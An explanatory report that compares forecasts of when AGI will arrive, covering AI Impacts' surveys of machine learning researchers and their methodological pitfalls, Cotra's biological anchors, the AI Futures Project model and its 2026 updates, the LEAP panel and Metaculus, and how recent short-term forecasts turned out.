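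The same six years without AGI can therefore triple the forecast or cut it by more than half, depending on what happened during them. To choose between 12% and 1.5%, a forecaster has to look at what AI systems can now do, as forecasts based on recent progress try to do.

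## Surveys of machine learning researchers

Machine learning researchers know how AI systems work and see them improve, so they can base their forecasts on more than the number of years AI research has gone without producing AGI. AI Impacts has surveyed them four times, each time asking when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will be feasible.

| Fieldwork | Population | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI by | Years away |
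|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Authors at two conferences | 352 | 2061 | 45 |
| June to August 2022 | Authors at two conferences | 738 | 2060 | 37 |
| October 2023 | Authors at six venues | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 |
| December 2024 | Authors at six venues | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 |

The two conferences are NeurIPS and ICML. In 2023 AI Impacts added three more (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and a journal, JMLR. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the 2022 and 2023 rounds together. The results of the December 2024 round came out only in September 2026, and the figures here come from Portfolio. AI Impacts describes the 2024 round as the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, but its own list shows more respondents in 2023.

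*What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022) gives the 2022 survey's date as 2059, a year earlier than the later paper does. Both give a wait of about 37 years, so the difference is probably due to rounding.

The survey asks when HLMI will be feasible, not when anyone will use it. It also tells respondents to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", so they are supposed to ignore the chance that a war or a worldwide ban will delay AI by decades. Davidson's models don't make this assumption, so the survey's probabilities would be somewhat lower if they also allowed for such disruptions.

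The expected date hardly moved between 2016 and 2022. It then moved thirteen years earlier in about fifteen months, and another five years earlier by the end of 2024. ChatGPT came out between the 2022 and 2023 rounds. The questions had barely changed, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). The added venues don't explain the shift either, because authors from those venues gave similar answers to those from the original two.

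Unlike the median in Davidson's model, the survey's median has moved closer as years have passed without AGI, because researchers can treat a year of better systems as evidence that AGI is nearer.

Two older surveys are not directly comparable with this series. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom polled AI experts in 2012 and 2013 using a definition of HLMI that was much easier to meet. Baobao Zhang and colleagues ran a follow-up to the 2016 survey in 2019, but AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) notes that they reworded many of the questions, including the definition of HLMI.

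### How individual answers become one curve

Each survey respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability, for example a 10% chance within five years, 50% within twenty and 90% within fifty. AI Impacts then fits a gamma distribution to the three pairs. Gamma distributions are a family of lopsided curves, each defined by two numbers, that start at zero and can have a long tail. The fitted curve gives a probability for every year, including years the respondent did not mention.

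AI Impacts averages these curves to get the aggregate forecast, taking the mean of the respondents' probabilities for each year. The 50% date is the year when this mean reaches 50%, which isn't the same as the average of the dates people gave.

Averaging the answers would be useless because a few respondents entered enormous numbers. Adamczewski (2024) published the raw answers from the 2023 round in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*. Among respondents who estimated when there would be a 90% chance of HLMI, the median answer was 50 years and the mean was about 457,000 years.

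Probabilities can't go above 100%, so no single answer can distort their average in that way, but a minority can still have a large effect. Suppose three researchers put the chance of HLMI by 2043 at 2%, 10% and 90%. The average is 34%, although two of the three think HLMI by then is unlikely. People who expect HLMI soon pull the average up in the early years of the survey's curve, and people who expect it very late or never pull it down in the later years. The aggregate forecast therefore starts rising sooner than the typical respondent's curve and flattens out more.

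Whether this is a fault depends on how one uses the result. The median answer better shows what a typical researcher thinks, but someone who needs a probability for planning and has no idea which researchers are right has a good reason to use the average. Averaging gives each respondent's answer equal weight, much as Davidson's hyperprior does with his models.

The average also hides how much researchers disagree. When AI Impacts asked in 2023 for the chance of HLMI within twenty years, the median answer was 30%. But 15% of respondents gave 4% or less, and another 15% gave 75% or more. The published graph shows a narrow confidence band around the aggregate curve, and Grace and colleagues warn readers not to mistake that narrow band for agreement. It is narrow because thousands of people took part, which makes the average precise even when their answers differ widely.

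### Asking for a year or asking for a probability

AI Impacts asks a random half of its respondents how many years it will take for the probability of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. It asks the other half for the probability of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years.

The two halves gave different answers, although both questions ask about the same curve and should produce roughly the same results. In 2023, the median answers from people who gave years were 5 years for a 10% chance and 20 years for a 50% chance. The median answers from people who gave probabilities were 10% within 10 years and 50% within 40 years, twice as long in both cases.

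The aggregate forecasts show the same ratio. The 50% date is 17 years away (about 2040) for respondents who gave years and 34 years away (about 2057) for those who gave probabilities. The published date of 2047 combines the two groups' answers.

Asking for a year instead of a probability also produces earlier estimates for ordinary jobs, so the vagueness of "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) doesn't seem to cause the effect. When AI Impacts asked half the respondents for the chance that machines could replace retail salespeople by 2043, the median answer was 50%. When it asked the other half for the year in which that chance would reach 50%, about 85% named 2043 or earlier. The effect also appeared in the 2016 and 2022 surveys, in the same direction.

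The survey doesn't show which half of the respondents to believe. For a question about 2036, there is some reason to prefer those who gave probabilities, since they answered a question of that form and their answers need less processing. That doesn't make their answers more accurate, though, and the periods they were given may have influenced them by suggesting that 10 to 40 years was the natural range to think about.

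The effect does not explain the change between 2022 and 2023. Even the half of the 2023 sample with later estimates put the 50% date 34 years away, compared with 37 years for the whole 2022 sample.

### Every task or every occupation

Changing what respondents are asked to forecast makes a bigger difference. AI Impacts also asks about "full automation of labor", when machines could carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Occupations consist of tasks, so someone who forecasts when machines will be able to do every task (HLMI) should expect full automation of labor at about the same time or earlier.

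| Round | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance for every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Grace and colleagues point to two differences between the questions that may contribute to the gap. The instruction to assume that science continues undisrupted appears only in the HLMI question. Before the question about every occupation, respondents had to forecast the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name an occupation they expected to be among the last automated.

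The second difference seems more likely to matter. Someone who has just tried to think of the hardest job to automate will have that job in mind when answering the next question, which is about all jobs. Someone who reads "every task" without doing this first may picture a typical office task and never consider the most difficult ones. If that is the explanation, the later dates come from the more careful answers. But naming a hard job may instead lead people to overestimate how long it will take to automate, and the survey provides no way to tell which explanation is right.

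In the survey, AI Impacts also asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they started working in it. If progress continues at the same rate, the median answer implies that human-level performance is 19 years away, which is close to the 24 years for HLMI and far below the 93 years for every occupation. However, HLMI requires human-level performance in all areas, so the slowest would determine its date, and half of the answers imply a wait longer than 19 years. On the other hand, the calculation ignores acceleration, and 60% of respondents said their area had progressed faster in the second half of their time in it, against 17% who said the first half.

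The dates 2047 and 2042 are unreliable estimates of the year by which researchers think human-level AI is as likely as not. A change of wording moved the 2023 date by 69 years, about five times the 13-year drop since 2022. The trend toward earlier dates is more reliable than any of the dates themselves, because the date for automating every occupation also moved earlier in both 2023 and 2024.

People who know the survey only from news reports have probably seen just the earlier date. Adamczewski found that the HLMI results had been reported far more widely than the results for occupations, although the 2023 paper gave both equal prominence. When Grace announced the 2022 results, her post gave the HLMI date and acknowledged that it was "biasedly not including" the answers about full automation.

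### What the reanalysis changed

Adamczewski reanalyzed the 2023 survey answers to see how much the published results depended on analytical choices. He combined the questions about tasks and occupations into one forecast, used the median respondent for each year instead of the average, replaced the gamma distributions with more flexible curves, and showed the spread of opinion on the graph.

| Forecast from the 2023 answers | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
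|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Every occupation, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both combined, Adamczewski's method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(The 2110 for every occupation is his figure. The paper has 2116.)

Adamczewski's 50% date of 2073 is 26 years later than the 2047 date in the headlines, but it would be a mistake to treat it as a correction. He has moderate confidence that combining the two questions is an improvement and very low confidence that using the median is, and these two changes affect the date most. He has high confidence that the flexible curves are an improvement, but they make hardly any difference.

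The gamma distribution has two adjustable parameters and must fit three points, so for some respondents it matched two of their answers but not the third. One person gave a 90% chance within 150 years, while the fitted curve gave 99.98%, reducing the chance of a longer wait from 1 in 10 to 1 in 5,000. Such errors were always in the 10% or 90% answer, never the 50% answer, which helps explain why they have little effect on the aggregate forecast.

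Choosing between the average and the median is harder. An average of probabilities barely changes when a forecaster says 0.1% instead of 1%, although that is a tenfold difference. If one forecaster says 10% and another says 1%, the average is 5.5%. If the second says 0.1%, the average is still about 5%. Statisticians sometimes use the geometric mean of the odds, which would give 3.2% in the first case and 1.0% in the second.

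Adamczewski couldn't apply that method to the survey because many of the fitted curves give probabilities indistinguishable from 0% or 100%, and a single such value pulls the result to the same extreme. When he capped the extremes, he found that the ordinary average behaves roughly as if every probability below 10% were 10% and every probability above 90% were 90%. He considers this a severe cap, since the survey includes questions about people's 10% and 90% dates.

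Many researchers put the chance of AGI in the near term below 10%, so the way the average treats low estimates affects forecasts for 2036. If these researchers have good reasons for their estimates, the average is too high. But if they are overconfident, as people who give extreme probabilities often are, the average correctly gives their estimates less weight.

Adamczewski recommends giving two points on the curve instead of a single date. In his version, the median respondent puts the chance that machines can do all tasks or occupations at 20% by 2048 and 80% by 2103. The middle half of respondents ranged from 1% to 60% for 2048, and from 25% to 100% for 2103.

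### The survey's probability for 2036

Comparing the survey with Davidson's forecasts requires a probability for 2036, but the published results give only dates. One can estimate it from the 2023 curve for HLMI, which passes 10% in 2027, 20% in 2031 and 50% in 2047. A straight line between the last two points gives 29% for 2036. The curve rises more steeply before 2031 than after it, so it probably runs slightly above the line, at about 30%.

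The same method gives estimates for the other versions of the question. People who gave probabilities put the chance of HLMI at an average of 18% within ten years and 35% within twenty, which implies about 23% by 2036. If the two halves together average 30%, the people who gave years must average about 37%. The forecast for every occupation reaches 10% in 2037, so it is just under 10% for 2036.

Only the 50% date is available for the 2024 round. If its curve has the same shape as the 2023 curve, compressed so that the 50% point falls 18 years after the survey instead of 24, the chance of HLMI by 2036 is about 35%.

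| Round and question | Approximate chance by 2036 |
|---|---|
| 2023, HLMI, all respondents | 30% |
| 2023, HLMI, people who gave probabilities | 23% |
| 2023, HLMI, people who gave years | 37% |
| 2023, every occupation | just under 10% |
| 2024, HLMI, all respondents | 35% |

These figures are estimated from a few published data points, and any of them could easily be off by two or three percentage points. The differences between the rows are much larger than that.

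The estimate in the row for every occupation is close to Davidson's 8%, but the two forecasts don't agree, since full automation is a harder target than AGI and they rely on different evidence. Researchers put the chance of HLMI by 2036 about three times as high as the chance of full automation, so how much they disagree with Davidson depends on which answer one uses. One therefore can't simply say that researchers expect human-level AI much sooner than succession-style models do.

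These figures also need the same adjustment for elapsed time as Davidson's. The 2023 curve placed roughly 10% of its probability on HLMI arriving by about now. If HLMI has not arrived by the end of 2026, the remaining chance by 2036 is

(30% − 10%) / (100% − 10%) ≈ 22%

The drop is smaller for the 2024 round because less time has passed since the survey. If that round's curve placed about 7% of the probability before the end of 2026, its 35% falls to 30%.

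Both results would be different if researchers were asked today, because they would also consider what AI systems have learned to do since the survey.

### Who answered and who didn't

For the December 2024 round, AI Impacts emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%. Nearly a quarter of the replies came from people outside the survey's intended population, whom AI Impacts had invited by mistake. Removing them left 1,580 replies.

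A 10% response rate could bias a survey's results substantially. Suppose the people who replied give HLMI a 35% chance by 2036 on average, and the 90% who didn't reply would have said 20%. The average for everyone invited would then be 21.5%. The response rate alone doesn't show whether the two groups differ, or in which direction.

Grace and colleagues looked for such bias in the 2023 round and found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates, which makes it less likely that the sample leans heavily towards one type of researcher. But AI Impacts could only compare groups it could identify in advance, and it had no way of knowing what people thought about HLMI before they answered. Researchers who don't take the subject seriously may well ignore the invitation, as may those who are too busy building large models.

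Sarma and colleagues raise a related concern about expert surveys in general. People who are optimistic about a field's potential are more likely to go into it, so a survey of the field may overrepresent optimists even if everyone replies.

In the 2016, 2022 and 2023 survey rounds, researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those who took it in North America. Changing the share of each group in the sample would therefore change the aggregate forecast, even if every researcher's own forecast stayed the same.

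The survey probably has too few people from the companies that build the most advanced systems. It finds its population through published papers, and these companies have published less and less at the venues it uses. Portfolio reports that the survey's researchers acknowledge this.

There is some evidence that academics and company researchers hold different views. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025, from universities and from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The academics were more sceptical that AI would cause explosive growth. That is a different question from when HLMI will arrive, and 25 interviews are too few to establish the size of the difference, but the finding suggests that better coverage of the companies would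 make the survey's dates earlier.

The size of the shift depends on how many company researchers are missing from the sample. If company researchers gave a 60% chance of HLMI by 2036 and everyone else gave 30%, increasing the company researchers' share of the sample from 5% to 15% would raise the average by only three percentage points. Asking respondents for years instead of probabilities has a far larger effect.

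A forecaster might reasonably give company researchers more weight than their numbers alone justify, because they know more. In the same interviews, 17 of the 25 participants expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve AI systems with advanced coding or research skills for their own use. If that happens, academics will base their forecasts on older evidence than company researchers do. But company researchers are also less independent forecasters, because they have chosen to work on a goal they presumably think is achievable, and many of them stand to gain if others think so too.

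Public criticism of the survey has focused on its other results. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticized headlines that announced a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity, based on the 2023 round. That result is not about dates, but doubts about who replied would also apply to the timeline estimates. In *FAQ*, an AI Impacts post on the survey's methods, Grace argued that misunderstandings had led people to underestimate the survey's robustness. She accepted some of the blame because her 2022 announcement had described the method very briefly.

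### How the forecasts have held up

Grace and colleagues note that the respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting, and advise against treating their predictions as a reliable guide to the truth. The natural way to judge their accuracy is to check earlier predictions against what happened.

The forecasts for HLMI itself can hardly be tested yet. Respondents in the 2023 round gave it a 10% chance of arriving by 2027, so it probably wouldn't arrive by then even if they were right.

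The survey also asks about narrower milestones. The 2023 survey had 39, including folding laundry, writing a song that passes for a Taylor Swift hit and building a payment processing website from scratch. These should be easier to check, but a milestone counts as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could reach it in less than a year, whether or not any of them tries. A public demonstration can therefore prove that a forecast was too late, but a forecast may have been right even if no demonstration appears, because it is possible that no laboratory tried.

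Without a clean score, the forecasts can still be judged by how they have changed. If researchers were using all the evidence they had, outsiders shouldn't be able to predict the direction of the next revision. If anything, the date for HLMI should drift later with each year that passes without it. Instead, the date has moved earlier in every round since the first, by one year, then thirteen, then five. This pattern suggests that researchers used to underestimate how fast AI would progress.

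The evidence that researchers are consistently too pessimistic is weaker than it looks, however. Most of the shift toward earlier dates happened between two rounds, so it may reflect one large surprise rather than a lasting bias. The forecast date for automating every occupation first moved 28 years later, from 2136 to 2164, and only then became earlier. Of the 18 milestones that AI Impacts had already asked about in 2016, 15 had later dates in the newer rounds and three had earlier ones. Some of this is unavoidable, since anyone who expected a milestone within five years and thinks it still hasn't been reached must now name a later year. But researchers who had been too pessimistic in general would have moved more of those dates earlier.

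The forecasts for milestones have also been steadier than the forecast for HLMI. Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast dates for the 32 milestones in both rounds moved earlier by one year on average, and 11 of them moved later. The date for HLMI moved earlier by thirteen years. Part of the difference arises because most of the milestones were less than ten years away and had less room to move. Even so, it is odd that researchers changed their view of the final goal so much after changing their view of the steps towards it so little. They may have learned something in 2023 about how the steps fit together, or they may have had no firm opinion about HLMI and been swayed by a year of striking news.

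In 2023 researchers gave all but six of the 39 milestones at least an even chance of being feasible within ten years. They expected several by 2028, including the payment website and an AI system that can fine-tune a language model by itself. By 2033 there should be enough results for a better test of whether the researchers' near-term forecasts deserve trust. Their forecasts of HLMI for 2036 would still need a separate argument, because someone can predict individual tasks well and still have little idea when machines will be able to do all of them.

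## Forecasts from models of AI progress and from forecasting panels

Forecasters who build a model have to write down their assumptions, whereas survey respondents can give a date without explaining it. A reader can therefore see which assumptions the model's date depends on and try changing them. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" model starts from the human brain, while the AI Futures Project's December 2025 model starts from how quickly AI systems are getting better at programming.

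### Biological anchors

Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, wanted to know when someone could afford to train a transformative AI system, which she defined as software that could make the world economy grow about ten times as fast.

She began with an estimate of the brain's computing power, 10¹⁵ operations a second, the same figure Davidson used. She guessed that a transformative system would need ten times as many, because engineers would probably produce a less efficient design than evolution had.

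She then used biology to make six estimates of how much computing it would take to train such a system. The lowest and highest are the lifetime and evolution figures that Davidson also used, about 10²⁴ and 10⁴¹ operations. Three estimates between these assume a neural network about as powerful as a brain. They differ in how long the system must act before its trainers can tell whether it did well, which is about a second for guessing the next word but perhaps months for running a research project. Longer attempts need more computing. The sixth estimate used the amount of information in the human genome. Cotra gave the three neural network estimates 65% of the weight, evolution and the genome 10% each, and the lifetime estimate 5%. She reserved the last 10% for the possibility that none of these amounts would be enough.

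Finally, she forecast how much computing people could buy. She assumed that the price of computing would halve about every two and a half years, and that better algorithms would halve the amount of computing needed every two or three years. Spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years until it levelled off at 1% of US economic output.

At GPT-3's price, a dollar bought about 6.5 × 10¹⁶ operations. If that price halves twelve times by 2050, a $400 billion training run could use roughly 10³² operations, and a thousandfold gain from better algorithms would make that equivalent to 10³⁵ operations with 2020 methods. That is far more computation than a human brain does in a lifetime, but far less than the total over evolution. Cotra's median was about 2050, and she put the chance by 2036 at about 15%. Because the anchors are so far apart, the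 date depends heavily on how they are weighted, and facts about brains don't determine the weights.

In August 2022 Cotra moved her median to about 2040 and raised her probability for 2036 to about 35%. One reason was that she now thought a less capable AI system might be enough, if it could automate much of AI research and so help to build the rest. Programming also gives quick feedback, which made the kinds of training that need less compute look more plausible.

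Cotra now works at METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), she said in November 2026 that some evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year". She was warning about one reading of the evidence and did not give a new median.

### The AI Futures model

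The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027. The group's later model forecasts a series of milestones, and only the last is comparable to AGI.

| Milestone | Definition |
|---|---|
| Automated coder | The leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding |
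| Superhuman AI researcher | A company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human researchers in the world with no AI |
| Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) | At least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |

The project itself uses "AGI" to mean TED-AI. This is close to Davidson's definition, but it has no limit on cost.

The model tracks "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as extra computing power. The first version estimated how much effective compute an automated coder needs by extrapolating METR's time horizon. The time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do the programming tasks that an AI system completes with a given reliability, usually 50% or 80%.

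The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains why the forecasts shifted in April to earlier dates. Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland had assumed that the time horizon doubled every 5.5 months, but after seeing newer models they shortened this to 4 and 4.5 months respectively. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon an automated coder would need, from three years to one.

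The best 80% horizon at the time was about an hour and a half. A year of work is about 2,000 hours, a little over ten doublings away. At four months each, these would take until about October 2029, more than a year after Kokotajlo's median at the time, mid-2028. Reaching a one-year horizon by mid-2028 therefore requires the doublings to get faster. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that people strongly disagree about how much speedup to expect, and that no particular horizon clearly corresponds to an automated coder.

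In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) prefer to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. In the simplest version, the gain above 1x doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo put the uplift in August 2026 at 2x, the doubling time at five months and the uplift of an automated coder at 20x. The gain must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in May 2028.

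The present uplift is the weakest input. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04x to 1.2x, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees reported an average of 4x. If the other inputs stay the same, starting from 1.2x moves the date to May 2029, and 4x moves it to September 2027. The evidence that uplift is rising fast comes largely from comparing that 4x with an earlier figure of 1.25x, but the earlier figure was a median among heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool, and the later one was a geometric mean from a different survey.

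The project also extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. All three methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates, which made him somewhat more confident, since he had guessed the inputs before seeing the results. The agreement would be stronger evidence if different people had chosen the inputs. The project says its authors may have been unconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views.

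The full model includes a feedback loop. As AI systems take on more of the programming, researchers improve algorithms faster, which raises effective compute and produces better AI programmers. Later the systems also improve at "research taste", the skill of choosing which ideas and experiments to pursue. An August update added a delay to this loop, because a company has to train a new model before it benefits from most software improvements. The delay made very rapid progress after the automated coder less likely in the model.

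| Median date for an automated coder | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |

The August medians don't show how much the three forecasters disagree about the chance of a long delay. Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance of an automated coder by April 2030, while Lifland's forecast doesn't reach 90% until October 2070. Brendan Halstead's inputs gave a chance of nearly 90% by January 2035, but he lowered it to 80% to allow for what the model left out. Lifland also moves his dates later for this reason. In 2025, the group's earlier model gave a median of December 2028 for a slightly stronger milestone, but he preferred 2030, which he now thinks looks closer to the truth.

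Since August, all these forecasts have also assumed that AI develops as fast as technically feasible. A government or a company could slow it down, so the chance of reaching each milestone by a given date is somewhat lower than forecast.

### The November 2026 update

In November METR published the results of an eleven-week investigation by four of its researchers inside Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic's AI was improving about twice as fast as in previous years, with a plausible range of 1.3x to 3x, and guessed that AI itself was responsible for roughly 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) use these figures in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* to calculate that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7.

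They did not expect this in August, when even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the most aggressive, put the chance of a speedup that large by November below 4%. All the authors now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, and they put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35% to 65%, provided nobody deliberately slows development much. Their headline figures don't include a probability for 2036, but it can't be lower than the one for 2028.

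The new dates come only from runs of the model in which the speedup reached 1.7x by November. In these runs, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. The runs are a small and unusual part of the August forecast, so they are a shaky basis for a date. A forecaster who had trusted the August model would also have suspected that METR's estimate was too high. If AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration across METR's whole range, the speedup due to AI could be anything from about 1.2x to 2.4x.

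Several simpler extrapolations don't depend on those runs. One assumes that AI systems' research taste keeps improving at its recent rate, and gives July or September 2027. The others give dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. One of these uses a model by Tom Davidson, whose succession-style forecast gave an 8% chance of AGI by 2036. The model implies superintelligence within about a year if AI can keep accelerating its own progress through better software alone. Davidson's two results are compatible because the succession-style forecast deliberately leaves out the evidence that the model uses.

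Most of these extrapolations use evidence from Anthropic, including employees' estimates of how much AI helps them, so they are not fully independent of one another. Outsiders can't check some of the most important evidence, because Anthropic redacted it from METR's report. In the company's main statement on the report, quoted by Mother Jones, co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but wrote that it was "hard to say exactly how much".

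People who find the report convincing still disagree about the date. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. In an earlier post, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi argued that forecasters should have revised their forecasts before METR's report, because six weeks earlier Anthropic had estimated a speedup of at least 1.5x.

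### The LEAP panel

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly asks the same group of people questions about AI. It began in 2025 with more than 300 experts, including computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and staff of AI companies. The panel also includes about 60 superforecasters (people with outstanding records in geopolitical forecasting tournaments) and a sample of the public.

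Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the round held between 20 April and 11 May 2026. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. The system may cost up to five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. A footnote instead describes the target as outperforming the best humans on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which is a higher standard of performance.

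Panelists first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. They then gave the year they would expect this if it happens at all. The median expert gave a probability of 80%. For the year, the experts' median was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

The 2050 date therefore leaves out the 20% chance that the panel won't agree that AGI exists before 2100. Including it gives a probability by 2050 of

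80% × 50% = 40%

The overall probability reaches 50% when the second part reaches 62.5% (50% / 80%). Linear interpolation between the 2050 and 2065 figures gives a date of around 2057. This is approximate because it multiplies the medians of two sets of answers rather than combining each person's own answers.

The institute published no figure for 2036. The same multiplication gives 20% by 2039, so the 2036 figure should be lower, at about 15% if the probability before 2039 is spread evenly.

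The answer also depends on when the panel agrees that AGI has arrived, which could be later than the arrival itself. Prominent researchers reached opposite conclusions about GPT-6 Astra, and a similar dispute could delay majority agreement on the panel for years.

### Metaculus

Metaculus is a public website where anyone can enter forecasts and revise them as news comes in. It has two long-running questions about AGI. The easier one, on "weakly general AI", requires a single system to pass a version of the Turing test, do well on a reading test and a maths exam, and learn an old video game. The harder one requires a system to pass a two-hour Turing test with expert questioners, score highly on knowledge and programming tests, and direct a robot to assemble a model car.

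According to Sarma and colleagues, Metaculus forecasts of the time until AGI fell from about fifty years to about five by 2025, even for the question that includes robotics. In late July 2026, the site's own list of AGI questions showed forecasts of August 2028 for the easier question and October 2032 for the harder one, with at least 1,800 forecasters on each.

The list doesn't include a probability for 2036, but a median in 2032 implies more than 50% by then. Neither question quite matches Davidson's definition of AGI. A system could pass every test on the harder list and still be bad at many office jobs, or it could do all of those jobs and might still fail the list because it couldn't direct the robot.

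### How forecasts for 2025 and 2026 turned out

None of these AGI forecasts has been settled, but some of the same people have made one-year predictions. At the end of 2024, AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, began collecting forecasts for 2025. 421 people took part, and Epoch AI reviewed the results.

| Measure | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
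|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

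These are good forecasts for such fast-moving numbers, apart from those for Cybench and revenue, which were too low. The forecasters overestimated public concern about AI, predicting that 2% of Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6% did.

Half of the forecasters expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030. Those who expected it later were slightly more accurate, but the difference was not statistically significant. This is weak evidence about people who expect AGI to take many decades, because 90% of the forecasters expected HLMI by 2040, so most of the "long timelines" group had picked a year in the 2030s.

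Even a clearer result might not have settled much. Epoch AI points out that people can agree on next year's test scores and disagree about what the scores mean. Ege Erdil, who has argued for timelines of several decades, expects AGI much later than Lifland does, partly because he considers such scores weaker evidence of progress towards it.

The LEAP experts' forecasts for METR's time horizon look too low. In April and May 2026, their median forecast for the longest 80% time horizon by the end of the year was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. That was only slightly below their forecast, with more than seven months of the year left. The median expert also expected the horizon to reach eight hours by 2030. That is less than one and a half doublings from Mythos's result, so each doubling would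 have to take more than two and a half years, whereas Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed about four months. The superforecasters expected eight hours by 2028, which still looks slow. The LEAP experts seem to be underestimating progress on tests, and if their AGI dates rely on the same expectations, those dates are probably too late.

By contrast, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* scenario initially overestimated the pace of AI progress. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that the quantities they could measure were advancing at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They later raised this to about 75%, and in August the AI Futures Project gave a range of 70% to 90%. The scenario correctly predicted the rise of automated coding in early 2026, but its prediction that China would merge its AI companies' efforts into a national project in the middle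 of the year was apparently wrong. By November, the estimated speedup from AI was five months ahead of the scenario, so on this measure the scenario had predicted too little progress.

The technology writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasters still overestimate AI because they rely on tests with clear right answers. He instead uses data on how OpenAI's and Google's own staff, whose work is messier, use AI. Between June and October 2026, the length of real tasks that AI could complete with 80% reliability at OpenAI grew much more slowly than *AI 2027* or an extrapolation of METR's chart had implied. Naam used little data from Anthropic because it had not released comparable figures. METR's estimate of a twofold speedup comes from Anthropic and from scores on well-specified tests, so that estimate and Naam's finding could both be right.

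## The estimates side by side, and why they differ

The estimates for the end of 2036 range from about 4% to well over 50%. They start from different dates and forecast different things, so the table gives each one's target and assumptions. An asterisk marks an interpolated or recalculated figure, and a dash means there is no published figure to work from. The second-to-last column adjusts the probability by assuming the target hasn't arrived by the end of 2026. Forecasts made during 2026 hardly need this adjustment. The 20% for the 2016 survey comes from Karnofsky's 2021 essay *AI Timelines*.

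| Forecast | Made in | Target | Takes as given | By end of 2036 | Same, if not by end of 2026 | Median year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace's rule | 2021 | AGI | No AGI by end of 2020 | 20% | 12%* | 2085* |
| Davidson's calendar-year model | 2021 | AGI | No AGI by end of 2020 | 4% | 3%* | 2383* |
| Davidson's combined estimate | 2021 | AGI | No AGI by end of 2020 | 8% | 3% to 5%* | After 2100 |
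| AI Impacts survey | 2016 | HLMI | Science continues undisrupted | 20% | – | 2061 |
| Cotra's biological anchors | 2020 | Transformative AI | Computing power is the main bottleneck | 15% | – | About 2050 |
| Karnofsky's own view | 2021 | Transformative AI | None stated | Over 10% | – | About 2060 |
| Cotra's own view | 2022 | Transformative AI | None stated | 35% | – | About 2040 |
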